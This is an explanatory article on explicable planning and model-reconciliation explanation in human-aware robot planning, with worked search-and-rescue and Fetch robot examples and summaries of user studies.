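# Explicability and explanation in human-aware AI: distinct goals or a continuum?

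## What are explicability and explanation, and when does a robot need them?

Human-aware planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine should choose its actions when people watch it or work beside it. An ordinary planner looks for the most efficient way to reach a goal. A human-aware planner also has to consider what those people expect, because a plan that makes sense given what the robot knows can look baffling, or even dangerous, to someone who knows less or knows something different. Explicability and explanation are two ways of dealing with this problem. A robot is explicable when it acts roughly as people expect. A robot explains when it follows its own best plan and gives people the facts they need to make sense of it. Most of the research on these two approaches comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which has worked on them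 since 2015.

### Planning problems

Both ideas build on a standard way of describing a task to a planner. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a planning problem as M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is in room 1" or "the corridor is clear". A state lists the facts that are true at a given moment, and all other facts in F are false. I is the robot's starting state. G is the goal, which includes only the facts that matter to the task. If the robot has to photograph a room, for example, G includes having the photograph but not which doors are open afterwards. A is the set of available actions, and C gives each action a cost, which might represent time or energy.

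Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can execute it, and effects, which add some facts to the state and delete others. For example, to move from room 1 to room 2, the robot must be in room 1 and the passage between the rooms must be clear. The move adds "the robot is in room 2", deletes "the robot is in room 1" and changes nothing else. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if executing it from the starting state leads to a state that satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost, so there may be several optimal plans.

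In this literature, the word "model" covers that whole description, not just a map. Two parties can hold different models of the same robot because they disagree about where the rubble lies, what the robot can lift, how long a manoeuvre takes, or what the robot is trying to achieve.

### Whose model?

A planner that works alone needs only one model, the robot's own (M^R). Once a person is involved, it has to keep track of more models.

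A helpful robot also needs some estimate of the person's goals and abilities. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a search team in which a human has found a victim and needs a medical kit but does not know where to find one. The robot has a kit but no time to deliver it, so it leaves the kit in a hallway it expects the human to use and tells the human where it is. To plan this, the robot needs a model of the human, denoted M^H_r in the papers. Much of the earlier work on human-aware planning dealt with this kind of model.

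Explicability and explanation both depend on the human's model of the robot, M^R_h, which is what the person believes about the robot's starting situation, goal, abilities and costs. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015), which introduced plan explicability, describes this as modelling "one level deeper", since the robot has to represent itself as the person sees it. The paper also notes that this is hard because the robot can't observe the person's model directly, and that model may differ from the robot's own in any number of ways, including the terms in which the person thinks about the task. In practice, the planner works with an estimate of the person's model.

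The two models of the robot also serve different purposes. Sreedharan and colleagues note that M^R is meant to be executable, so the robot can carry out any plan that is valid in it. M^R_h represents what a person expects of the robot, which may include things the robot cannot do. The robot therefore cannot simply replace its own model with the human's and plan with that.

Most of the papers simplify the setting further by treating the human as an observer who watches or receives the plan but takes no part in it. M^H_r is then no longer needed, and the only remaining problem is the difference between M^R and M^R_h.

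### Two maps, two best plans

Kambhampati (2019) illustrates the gap with a search-and-rescue mission in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, his published 2018 presidential address to the AI society AAAI. A human commander directs the search from a distance while a robot explores the building. Both start with the same map. The robot then discovers that fallen debris blocks the shortest path to its destination. The commander does not know this and still expects the robot to take that path.

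Kambhampati attaches no costs to the example, so the ones here are made up. Suppose the short route takes two moves and the detour takes four, each move costs 1, and clearing the debris costs 5. On the commander's map, the short route costs 2 and the detour costs 4, so the robot should take the short route. On the robot's map, the short route costs 7 because the robot has to clear the debris first, so the detour is better at 4. The goal and the robot's abilities are the same in both models, so the optimal plans differ only because of one fact about the building.

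The robot has two options. The explicable choice is to clear the debris and go through the corridor that the commander expects it to use. With these numbers, the plan cost is then 3 higher than necessary. Alternatively, the robot can take the detour and explain its choice by reporting that the shortest path is blocked. Once the commander marks the blockage on the map and recalculates, the detour has the lowest plan cost there too, and the robot's choice no longer looks odd.

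In this example, the commander expected the robot to use the corridor but did not expect it to stop and shift rubble. If the commander only follows the robot's position on a screen, the explicable option fits the expectation well. If the commander sees every action, shifting the rubble is one that the old map does not explain. How explicable a plan is depends on how one measures its distance from the expectation. Sreedharan and colleagues leave open the choice of measure, which may compare the costs of plans or the actions in them.

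### What the two terms mean

An explicable plan is one that the robot can execute and that is close to what the human's model of the robot predicts. If the robot can't execute the expected plan, the planner has to look for the closest plan that it can execute, which usually means giving up some efficiency. Some authors treat explicability as all or nothing. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes this binary version, in which a behaviour is explicable if it is one of the plans the human would have expected, and a graded version that uses distance from the closest expected behaviour. The graded version is more useful when the planner has no perfect option.

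Zhang and colleagues give a good example of why anyone would want this. A person asks a robot to darken a room that is too bright. The robot can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, and the person doesn't know it, breaking the bulbs may well take the least effort, but almost nobody would expect or want that. Planning that accounts for people's expectations as well as the robot's effort gives the robot a reason to adjust the blinds instead.

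"Explanation" here has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, namely a set of true facts about the robot's model, given to the human to change M^R_h. The literature calls this model reconciliation because it brings the human's model closer to the robot's. Kambhampati observes that a trivial way to do this is to send the human the whole of M^R. For most realistic tasks, that would require a lot of communication and, more importantly, be very hard for a person to take in. The planner should instead look for a minimal set of changes that makes the robot's behaviour explicable, which in the rescue example is a single fact.

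This differs from an older approach in which a planner justified its decisions by reference to its own model, regardless of what the listener understood. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a survey of the group's work, call this a "soliloquy". They accept that it may help an expert who is debugging the system and knows its internals well. It is unlikely to help someone who misunderstood the task to begin with. Physicians, by contrast, describe the same diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague.

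### When the need arises

A difference between the two models creates a problem only when it changes which plan is best, so that the robot's optimal plan looks wrong or wasteful to the person watching. If debris has fallen in a wing that neither route passes through, the commander's map is out of date, but the commander can still use it to predict the right plan.

A robot can surprise people in this way even when it has made no mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues compare it to watching a toddler make an excellent chess move. The move is correct but puzzling, because it does not fit what we believe about toddlers. They add that people should need less explanation as they get to know an agent and their model of it improves, which is how long-time collaborators can work together with hardly a word. Trust also reduces the need, since we are slower to demand reasons from someone we trust.

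The choice between the two remedies depends mostly on how difficult each would be. Explicable behaviour is a poor choice when the expected plan would take the robot far too much effort, or is unsafe or impossible. For example, a robot that cannot lift the debris cannot use the corridor, even if the commander expects it to. Explanation is a poor choice when communication is difficult. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, mention a robot in a collapsed building and a rover on Mars, either of which may have so little bandwidth that conforming to expectations is the better choice.

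All of this assumes that people become confused because they have the wrong facts, but they can also have the right facts and fail to work out what follows from them. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that differences in computing ability are another source of confusion, and that most current work assumes perfectly rational humans and agents. For example, a commander with a perfect map may still misjudge which of six winding routes is shortest, and there is no error in the map to correct.

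### Neighbouring terms

Researchers have proposed several other properties that make a robot's behaviour easier to understand, and the names are easy to confuse. Behaviour is legible when it reveals which of several possible goals the robot is pursuing. Behaviour is predictable when someone who has seen the beginning can tell what comes next.

A robot can have one of these properties without the others. If it can reach a known goal by two equally short routes, both are explicable because an observer would accept either, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take until it commits. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found in experiments that predictability and legibility can contradict each other. Explicability also differs from legibility, which helps an observer infer the robot's goal. In the original setting of Zhang and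 colleagues, a human gives the robot its goal and so already knows it, and the question is whether the robot's way of pursuing it makes sense.

Early papers used terms inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues noted that their term "predictability" was analogous to what Dragan's group called "legibility". Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, complained that the field's terms had "overlapping, and sometimes conflicting" meanings, and proposed a taxonomy to clarify them.

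In AI ethics, "explicability" also has an unrelated meaning. Luciano Floridi and colleagues list it among the principles that AI systems should satisfy, meaning roughly that people should be able to understand how a system works and hold someone responsible for it. A robot could fully meet that standard and still drive down a corridor that its commander considers the wrong one.

### One strategy or two?

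Researchers connected explanation with explicability soon after they introduced explicability. In 2015 Zhang and colleagues described explanation as a fallback, noting as a possible extension of their work that a robot would need to explain the situation if it could not find a plan that was both explicable and efficient. By July 2017 the overview of cognitive teaming by Chakraborti and colleagues presented the two side by side and suggested that a balance between them would be an "ideal middle ground".

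A month later, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* stated the problem more sharply, noting that the two processes "have remained separate". A planner either did its best to be explicable or produced explanations where people required them. The paper suggested that a mixture would often be better. In its example, a robot has just received a software update and can now perform complex new manoeuvres. Using them all at once may alarm its user, so the robot could reveal a few of the new abilities and do everything else in the old, less efficient way, letting the user catch up gradually. The paper's algorithm weighs the length of the explanation against the extra cost of the plan, and the results are described as lying along a "spectrum of optimal to explicable plans".

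*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) uses "spectrum" in a different sense. Its spectrum ranks the robot's valid plans from high to low inexplicability, based on how far they stray from expectation, and does not involve explanation.

Later work describes explicability and explanation as both connected and distinct. The survey *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* calls the two processes "intrinsically related", then lists being explicable, explaining and combining them as separate options for the agent. The keynote abstract *Synthesizing Explainable Behavior for Human-AI Collaboration* (Kambhampati, 2019) calls them "two different ways of exhibiting explainable behavior", but notes that a planner can balance the trade-offs between them. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues introduces explanation as an "alternate strategy" for maximising explicability. It also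 divides robot behaviour into two broad kinds: behaviour that follows the human's current model, which includes explicable behaviour, and behaviour that tries to change that model, which includes explanation.

Part of the difficulty is that "explicability" has two meanings in these texts. Sometimes it means a method, in which the robot changes its plan to suit what people expect. Explanation is then a rival method, because it leaves the plan alone and changes the expectation. At other times explicability means a property, the degree to which a plan fits the model the person currently holds. Explanation is then one way to increase explicability. In the rescue example, the detour is inexplicable before the robot reports the blockage and explicable afterwards, though its route has not changed.

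## How does a robot plan behaviour that people expect?

*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) states the definition of an explicable plan as two conditions. The plan π must reach the goal in the robot's own model, and its cost in the human's model must be close to the lowest cost possible there:

C(π, M^R_h) ≈ C*(M^R_h)

The left side is what the plan would cost if the person's beliefs were right, and the right side is the cost of an optimal plan in the person's model. If the two are equal, the plan is perfectly explicable, though it may still be a poor plan in the robot's own model.

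*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) uses the same comparison to define inexplicable behaviour. In the rescue example, the detour is inexplicable by a margin of 2 because it costs 2 more than the other route on the commander's old map.

This still leaves open how much efficiency the robot should give up. Zhang and colleagues combined the two concerns into one quantity for the planner to minimise:

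cost(π) + α · dist(π, expected plan)

Here the cost comes from the robot's model, dist measures how far the plan differs from the expected one, and α is a weight that the designer picks. Suppose the commander sees only the robot's position, so the corridor has a distance of 0, and use the margin of 2 as the detour's distance. The corridor then totals 7, because the robot has to clear the debris, and the detour totals 4 + 2α. The robot takes the detour if α is below 1.5 and clears the debris if α is above 1.5.

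### Measuring the distance between plans

The simplest distance is the difference in cost. However, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that using it assumes that the designer knows the person's cost function and that the person cares only about cost. People also notice which actions a robot takes and in what order. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, therefore used three distances from earlier research on comparing plans. Each runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

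- Action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans. It is 1 minus the number of actions they share, divided by the number of different actions in both plans together. If the plans contain five different actions between them and share three, the distance is 0.4.
- Causal link distance applies the same calculation to causal links. A link consists of an action, a fact that the action makes true, and the next action, which needs that fact. For example, picking up a cup makes it true that the robot is holding the cup, which the robot needs in order to put it on a tray.
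- State sequence distance goes through the two plans step by step, compares the facts that hold after each step, and averages the differences. If one plan is longer, every extra step counts as a complete mismatch.

A lane change shows why one distance isn't enough. In the paper's example, an autonomous car drifts left in three small moves and then switches on its left indicator. People expect the indicator first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0. The state sequence distance is greater than 0, because after one step of the expected plan the car is still in its lane with its indicator on, while after one step of the actual plan it is already drifting with its indicator off.

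The human's model may have several optimal plans, and the robot can't know which one the person has in mind. The method therefore compares the robot's plan with the optimal plan closest to it.

People then watch a plan and mark each action 1 if it makes sense to them and 0 if it doesn't. The plan's score is the fraction of actions marked 1, and a regression model predicts this score from the three distances. Kulkarni and colleagues tried four kinds of regression. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best, accounting for about 90% of the variation in one domain and 75% in another. Ridge regression, which predicts the score from a weighted sum of the distances, accounted for 54% and 31%, so people's judgements don't seem to follow such a simple rule. The paper mentions no separate test data for these figures, so they may overstate the models' accuracy.

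### Searching for an explicable plan

A planner builds plans one action at a time and can use the learned score to judge which partial plans look promising. But the score can rise or fall as a plan grows. A car that turns left into a parking space has done nothing odd so far, but if it then switches on its indicator, the score drops. A partial plan with a low score may also lead to an explicable complete plan. The first complete plan the planner finds is therefore not always the most explicable.

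Kulkarni and colleagues dealt with this using a method they call reconciliation search. The planner takes the partial plan with the highest predicted score, extends it with each action the robot can execute, and discards any extension that exceeds a cost limit. When a plan reaches the goal, the planner records it and continues until no options remain within the limit. The search produces a series of plans with increasingly high scores, but takes much longer.

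The researchers tested the method on a simulated car and a physical delivery robot. For the car, 20 licensed drivers answered eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave, and the researchers added the majority answers to the human's model. All 20 drivers, for example, said that the car should signal before changing lanes. The researchers left out two questions that divided opinion. The drivers also labelled the actions in 40 plans, which gave 159 training samples. Ten people then judged plans for 13 new problems, and the explicable plan scored higher on average than the lowest-cost plan in every one. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven of the problems and the same cost in the other six. In those six, a planner that minimised only cost would have had no reason to choose it over an odder plan.

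The delivery robot carried drinks and electronic devices on a tray. Its most efficient plan was to take both in one trip, while the explicable plan used separate trips in case the drink spilled. Nine people judged plans for eight new problems. The explicable plans again scored higher, and this time they were always less efficient.

The delivery result is less clear evidence about expectations. A domain expert wrote both models, and the human's model penalised risky combinations, such as a cup next to a device, which most people would consider sensible. The participants may have been approving of careful handling as much as recognising behaviour they expected.

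### Learning which actions make sense

Sometimes nobody can write down the human's model. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't need one. It assumes that people understand an action by connecting it to a task it serves. If they can't think of such a task, the action is inexplicable.

The paper illustrates this with a rover that has to store a resource and observe two locations. A person watching can label each action "collect", "store" or "observe", or leave the label empty. The rover drives to a resource and picks it up, which is clearly collecting. Then it passes up the nearby storage area and moves towards a place it needs to observe. This is surprising, but "observe" still fits. When it then drives back to where it just was, no label fits. The explicability of the plan is the fraction of its actions with at least one label.

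The robot learns to predict these labels with a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence while taking neighbouring labels into account. The model's inputs are the robot's actions and the facts that hold after each one. They could also include how smoothly the robot moves or how close it is to a person. The planner can use the predictions to choose among finished plans, or it can use them during the search. In the search, it roughly completes each partial plan, predicts the labels for the whole plan, and combines the result with a cost estimate.

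Zhang and colleagues first tried this in simulation, with a fixed rule supplying the labels in place of people. They gave the rover secret places to visit so that its behaviour would look odd. The predicted explicability was rough, usually between half and one and a half times the true value, but it was enough to produce significantly more explicable plans in every trial. Zhang and colleagues report that using the related predictability score raised plan cost by about 10%, but their step counts show an average increase of about 6.5%, from 23.1 steps to 24.6.

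In the experiment with people, a robot built towers from blocks. Some blocks looked the same as the others but were heavier, so the robot needed more effort to lift them. The robot might therefore leave a heavy block in place and move two light blocks on top of it, although a person would have expected fewer moves. The researchers trained the model on 23 problems, which they expanded to about 15,000 samples by renaming the blocks. For each of eight new problems, 13 people watched videos of two plans, one from a planner that minimised the robot's effort and one from the explicable planner.

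The participants could connect 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans to the task, compared with 77.8% in the optimal plans. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 for comprehensibility on average and the optimal plans 6.92. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers deliberately chose test problems where the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the differences would probably be smaller across ordinary tasks.

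Labels are easier to collect than a full model, but they can show that people find an action strange without showing which mistaken belief makes it strange. In the tower experiment, the only fact the participants lacked was which block was heavy, and the labels don't identify that missing fact.

### Changing expectations and uncertain outcomes

The early methods assume that the person's expectations stay fixed and that every action has a predictable result. Later work from Yu Zhang's group relaxed both assumptions.

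*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) lets the person's expectations change as they watch the robot act. At every step, the planner recomputes which plans the person would now consider. Any plan below a certain cost is a candidate, even if it isn't optimal in the person's model, and lower-cost plans are more likely. The more likely a plan is under that model, the more explicable it is. The planner still weighs this explicability score against the plan's cost.

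In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang (2022) studied settings where the same action can have different results, such as driving on a slippery road. The robot needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and one policy can lead to many different courses of events. Gong and Zhang defined explicability as how closely the actual probabilities of these courses of events match the probabilities that the person expects. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The robot maximises its expected reward minus λ times this divergence, where λ is a weight.

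The robot has to learn what the person expects. People watch pairs of short clips and choose the one they would expect more. From their choices, the robot learns a second reward function that is high for expected behaviour. Gong and Zhang show that this function combines two things the robot can't observe, the person's beliefs about how the world responds and the person's idea of what the robot will do. They also show that the robot never has to separate the two.

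In two of the simulations, the observer wrongly thought that the robot would slip on ice but drive easily on sand. When the sand was likely to trap the robot, it learned to take the icy path, contrary to the observer's expectation. When the sand only slowed it down, it took the sandy path. In the slower-sand case, its average return was 92.4, compared with 93.3 for a standard learner that ignored the observer, and its explicability score was 92.2, compared with 90.8. The differences are small, partly because the simulated observer's beliefs did not penalise the best path very heavily.

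They also ran a study with a simulated car on a sleety day. The car in front slows down abruptly, and the road is too slippery for braking to work well. Even so, 12 of the 14 participants with valid answers expected the brakes to slow the car effectively. The standard learner steered into another lane at once, and a learner trained only on human feedback braked and came dangerously close to the car ahead. The explicable policy braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants gave it an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for braking and 5.0 for steering immediately. The ratings differed significantly overall (p = 0.037), but the explicable policy's lead over plain braking is uncertain because there were so few raters and the paper reports no pairwise tests.

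### Limiting the price of conforming

All of these methods weigh explicability against cost or reward, which is a problem if the weight is wrong. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, point out that the two quantities are on different scales and that the weight doesn't limit how much the robot can lose by conforming to expectations. In their example, a robot handing a box to a person can put it down in one of two places. The person expects the closer one, but a cup stands next to it. Knocking over an empty cup hardly matters, but spilling a full one could cause an electric shock. The person may not be able to see whether the cup is full, and a robot that gives too much weight to expectations will use the closer spot either way.

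Hanni and colleagues replaced the weight with a limit. The robot looks for the policy with the highest return in the human's model, but considers only policies that satisfy

return in M^R ≥ δ · (best possible return in M^R)

The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. The condition must hold from every state, so the robot can't start safely and take an unacceptable risk later. The formula works for positive returns. For a task with costs, like the rescue mission, the equivalent is a cap on the total cost. If the cap is one and a half times the robot's optimal cost of 4, the robot can't take the corridor, which costs 7, however strongly the commander expects it to. If the cap is twice the optimal cost, the robot can clear the debris.

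The definition of explicability also became simpler. A policy is more explicable the better it does in the human's model, so there is no need for ratings or a separate measure of distance between plans. This assumes that the person reasons perfectly from what they believe. The safety guarantee holds only if unsafe behaviour leads to low returns in the robot's model. If the designer forgot to penalise a spill, the limit would not prevent one.

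There may be more than one best policy, so the exact algorithm finds the whole Pareto set, meaning every safe policy that no other safe policy beats outright. A faster, greedy version finds one of them. Hanni and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulations and on a physical robot, and found that ruling out unsuitable actions in advance reduced the computation. The approach assumes that the robot already has both models. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) extended the idea to robots that learn their behaviour, aiming to limit the risk during learning as well.

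### When a gap remains

If there is a limit on how much the robot will give up to meet people's expectations, it will sometimes do something they don't expect. If the cup is full, the safe robot puts the box in the more distant spot, and a person who thinks the cup is empty won't know why. In other cases, the robot can't do what people expect. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant where customers expect the robot waiter to pass between two tables, but it can't fit through and has to go around. Unless the restaurant is rearranged, the robot can only choose the least surprising available route.

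Explicable planning can't help any further at this point, because it doesn't change the person's beliefs. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore describe explicable plans and explanations as "complementary strategies". They recommend explicable plans when the person is busy with something critical or would have to absorb many corrections at once, since explanations add to the mental load. For safety reasons, Gong and Zhang's robot sometimes overrides what people want, and they write that a version for real use would have to explain why.

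## How does an explanation move a person's model toward the robot's?

In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own best plan and changes the person's beliefs instead. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* introduced this approach, and the same group's later work on explanation builds on it.

### The model reconciliation problem

A model reconciliation problem consists of the robot's plan π*, the robot's model M^R and the human's model of the robot M^R_h. The plan is optimal in M^R but may not be optimal in M^R_h. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an explanation E as a set of changes to the human's model that makes this equation true:

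C(π*, M^R_h + E) = C*(M^R_h + E)

Here M^R_h + E is what the person believes after accepting the explanation. Under those beliefs, no plan has a lower cost than the robot's. A plan that the robot cannot execute has infinite cost, so the equation holds only if the person believes the robot can execute its plan.

An explanation can make the plan a person expected look worse or the robot's plan look better. In the rescue example, reporting the debris makes the commander's preferred route less attractive. The 2021 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues describes a similar mission in which the commander's map wrongly shows rubble on the robot's path. When the robot reports that the path is clear, its plan becomes the best one on the commander's map. Rubble also blocks the route the commander expected, but the robot doesn't need to mention it.

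Showing that the plan would work is not always enough. If the commander's map also shows a collapsed shortcut as open, the commander will still think the shortcut is better after learning that the robot's path is clear. The definition therefore requires the plan to be optimal in the updated model, not just possible.

The basic method treats M^R_h as known and the person as a perfect planner.

### A robot that has to tuck its arm

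The standard example involves Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves. A person who thinks these steps are unnecessary could tip the robot over while steering it. The robot's task is to carry a block from one location to another, and the person's model differs from the robot's as follows.

| Action | Robot's model | Human's model of the robot |
|---|---|---|
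| Move | Requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Has neither requirement |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Only tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

The person expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put the block down. The robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. If each action takes one unit of effort, the robot's plan takes 4 units and the expected plan takes 3, so the tuck looks wasteful.

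The person is missing three facts, but learning that the robot can move only with its arm tucked is enough to explain the plan. With that fact added to the person's model, the plan they expected no longer works, and no plan is better than the robot's. The person still doesn't know that the robot has to lower its torso, or that tucking the arm does this automatically.

With three missing facts, there are eight possible states of the person's model. The next table works out the costs in each.

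| What the person has learned | Cost of the best plan | Cost of the robot's plan | Is the robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | 4 | Infinite | No |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 | 4 | No |
| Both requirements for moving | 5 | Infinite | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 | Yes |
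| Moving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three facts | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Revealing a true fact can make the robot's plan look worse. If the robot reveals only that moving requires a lowered torso, the person will expect it to use the crouch action. The robot's plan doesn't include that action, so the plan, which had looked slightly wasteful, now looks impossible.

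### Searching through models

To find an explanation, the planner first rewrites each model as a list of simple statements, such as "the robot starts at location 1", "moving requires a tucked arm" or "moving costs 1". The difference between the models is the set of statements that appear on only one list.

The search starts from the human's model. Each step either adds one statement from the robot's list or removes one not on that list. After each step, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan in the new model and compares its cost with that of the robot's plan. If the costs are equal, it has found an explanation. The planner tries changes one at a time, then in pairs, then in sets of three, and so on, so the first explanation it finds is as short as possible. For Fetch, the search ends after one step. If some facts are harder to take in than others, the designer can give them more weight and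 use the same search.

Searching for an explanation can take a long time because the planner has to solve a new planning problem for every model it checks, and n differences between the person's model and the robot's can produce 2^n models. The search therefore starts with facts about actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would currently expect. Facts about other actions can't change which of those two plans is better.

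Even so, the search time grows quickly with the number of differences between the models. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* reports tests in Blocksworld, a standard planning domain about stacking blocks. In one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

A faster version replaces the optimality test with three simpler checks. The plan has to work in the new model. Either it has to be better there than it was in the old model, or the plan the person expected has to have stopped working. Each action in the plan also has to achieve something that a later step needs. In two problems about transporting packages, this cut the search from nearly 100 seconds to 36. However, it returned three facts when the exact search had shown that at least five were needed, so the person could still have found a better plan after hearing the explanation.

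### Four kinds of explanation

The 2017 paper compares explanations by four properties. An explanation is complete if the plan is optimal in the person's updated model. It is concise if it contains few facts. It is monotonic if the plan stays optimal whatever else the person later learns about the robot's model. The fourth property is how easily the planner can compute the explanation.

- A **plan patch explanation** corrects everything the person has wrong about the actions in the robot's plan.
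- A **model patch explanation** corrects every difference between the two models.
- A **minimally complete explanation** (MCE) is the shortest one that is complete.
- A **minimally monotonic explanation** (MME) is the shortest one that is both complete and monotonic.

| Explanation | Complete? | Concise? | Monotonic? | Easy to compute? | Facts in the Fetch example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Not always | Usually | No | Yes | 3 |
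| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Yes | Not always | Often not | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not | 2 |

The plan patch can fail because it covers only the robot's plan, while the person may be wrong about the alternative. In the rescue example, the commander is right about every part of the detour, so the plan patch is empty. The detour still looks too long because the commander doesn't know about the debris in the corridor.

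A minimally complete explanation can fail later. Suppose the Fetch robot has explained that moving requires a tucked arm, and the person then reads in the manual that it also requires a lowered torso. The person thinks the robot has to tuck its arm and lower its torso separately, so the plan no longer seems to work. To prevent this, the robot can explain from the start that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. In the table of eight models, the plan then stays optimal even if the person learns that moving also requires a tucked arm.

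This monotonic explanation leaves out the single fact that made up the minimal explanation, but the table also contains another of the same length that includes it. The two are equally good by the planner's criteria, but people might prefer one. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) mention an earlier study in which people interpreted logically equivalent explanations differently and tended to prefer facts about the effects of actions.

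To find a monotonic explanation, the planner starts from the robot's full model and looks for the largest set of facts it can leave out, checking that the plan stays optimal whichever of them the person later learns. If leaving out a set of facts makes the plan suboptimal, the planner can ignore every larger set that contains it. In four Blocksworld problems with 1,024 possible models each, the planner had to examine between 32 and 128 of them.

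### Why not send the whole model?

The robot's whole model is hard for a person to take in. Even a model patch, which covers only its differences from the person's model, includes corrections that have nothing to do with the plan, so the person has to pick out the relevant ones.

To measure how much an explanation could be shortened, the researchers randomly deleted preconditions and effects from standard planning models to simulate a person's errors. In the Rover domain, where a planetary rover collects samples, the person's model had ten errors, but correcting one or two was enough. The plan patches contained nine or ten facts, so they were hardly shorter than the full model patch. In the package domain, the person's model had five errors, and even the shortest complete explanation had to correct four or five of them. How much an explanation can be shortened therefore depends on how many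 errors affect the plan. Real misunderstandings are unlikely to be random, so these results can't show how much shorter explanations would be for a typical user.

People don't always try to keep explanations brief. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) describe a study in which students justified a route by annotating a teammate's incorrect map. The 12 students with no limit on length mostly marked every difference from the correct map. Another ten, asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Marking every difference took little effort because there were few, but communicating all of them becomes a problem when there are many more.

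### Explicability as the test of an explanation

The equation for a successful explanation is the same as the one for a perfectly explicable plan, except that M^R_h + E replaces M^R_h. Explicability is therefore the test of success both for an explicable planner, which changes the plan, and for an explaining planner, which changes the person's model.

The book by Sreedharan and colleagues states this more generally. Let I(π, M) be a score for how interpretable plan π is to someone who holds model M. The robot should choose a set of messages μ such that

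I(π, M^R_h + μ) > I(π, M^R_h)

If usefulness is measured by explicability, a message is useful when it raises the plan's explicability score. Explanation can therefore help even when no plan the robot can execute scores well in the person's current model, provided the robot can communicate the necessary facts.

The search algorithm likewise changes the person's model step by step, checking after each change whether the plan is explicable yet. The designer can replace plan cost with another measure of explicability, such as how similar the plan is to the one the person expected. The search then proceeds as before but may stop at a different explanation.

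This is the strongest basis for treating explicability and explanation as connected, but the connection runs in one direction. This definition of explanation relies on explicability, while an explicable plan can be defined without mentioning explanation. Explanation is one way to make a plan explicable. This connection doesn't by itself place explaining and conforming on a single scale.

An explanation can also pass narrower tests without making the plan explicable. People often ask why the robot didn't follow a particular alternative, which researchers call a foil. To answer, the robot only has to show that its plan is better than the foil, but the person may still know of a third plan that looks better than both.

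A stricter test is possible too. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, require a complete explanation to give the person the right cost as well:

C(π*, M^R_h + E) = C*(M^R_h + E) = C(π*, M^R)

In one example conversation, Amy wants to go to an outlet mall and Monica wants to go to the park. Amy doesn't know that the shops are closed for a holiday, that Monica's car is ready or that the rain will soon stop. In Amy's model, the mall costs 5 and the park costs 10. With the car and good weather, the costs fall to 1 and 9.

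Telling Amy about the holiday rules out the mall, which makes the park her best plan and therefore explicable. But Amy still thinks the park costs 10, while Monica knows it costs 9. Under the stricter definition, Monica must also mention the car and the weather. Explicability is then necessary but no longer sufficient for a complete explanation.

### Explanations that close part of the gap

An explanation can also be useful before the plan becomes fully explicable. The 2017 paper's general definition requires only that the gap between the robot's plan and the best plan becomes smaller:

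C(π*, M^R_h + E) − C*(M^R_h + E) < C(π*, M^R_h) − C*(M^R_h)

Completeness was an additional requirement in that paper. The 2021 paper and the book made it part of the definition of an explanation, although both still list plan patches, which may be incomplete, as a kind of explanation. The work on progressive and online explanation kept the weaker definition, which does not require completeness.

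Suppose the commander's map in the rescue example also shows a middle route that costs 3, between the short route at 2 and the detour at 4. Debris blocks the short and middle routes, and clearing either would cost 5. At first, the detour appears to cost 2 more than necessary. After the robot reports the debris on the short route, the commander expects it to take the middle route, and the gap falls to 1. When the robot reports the other blockage, the gap falls to 0. The first report alone counts as an explanation under the weaker definition, but the stricter one requires both.

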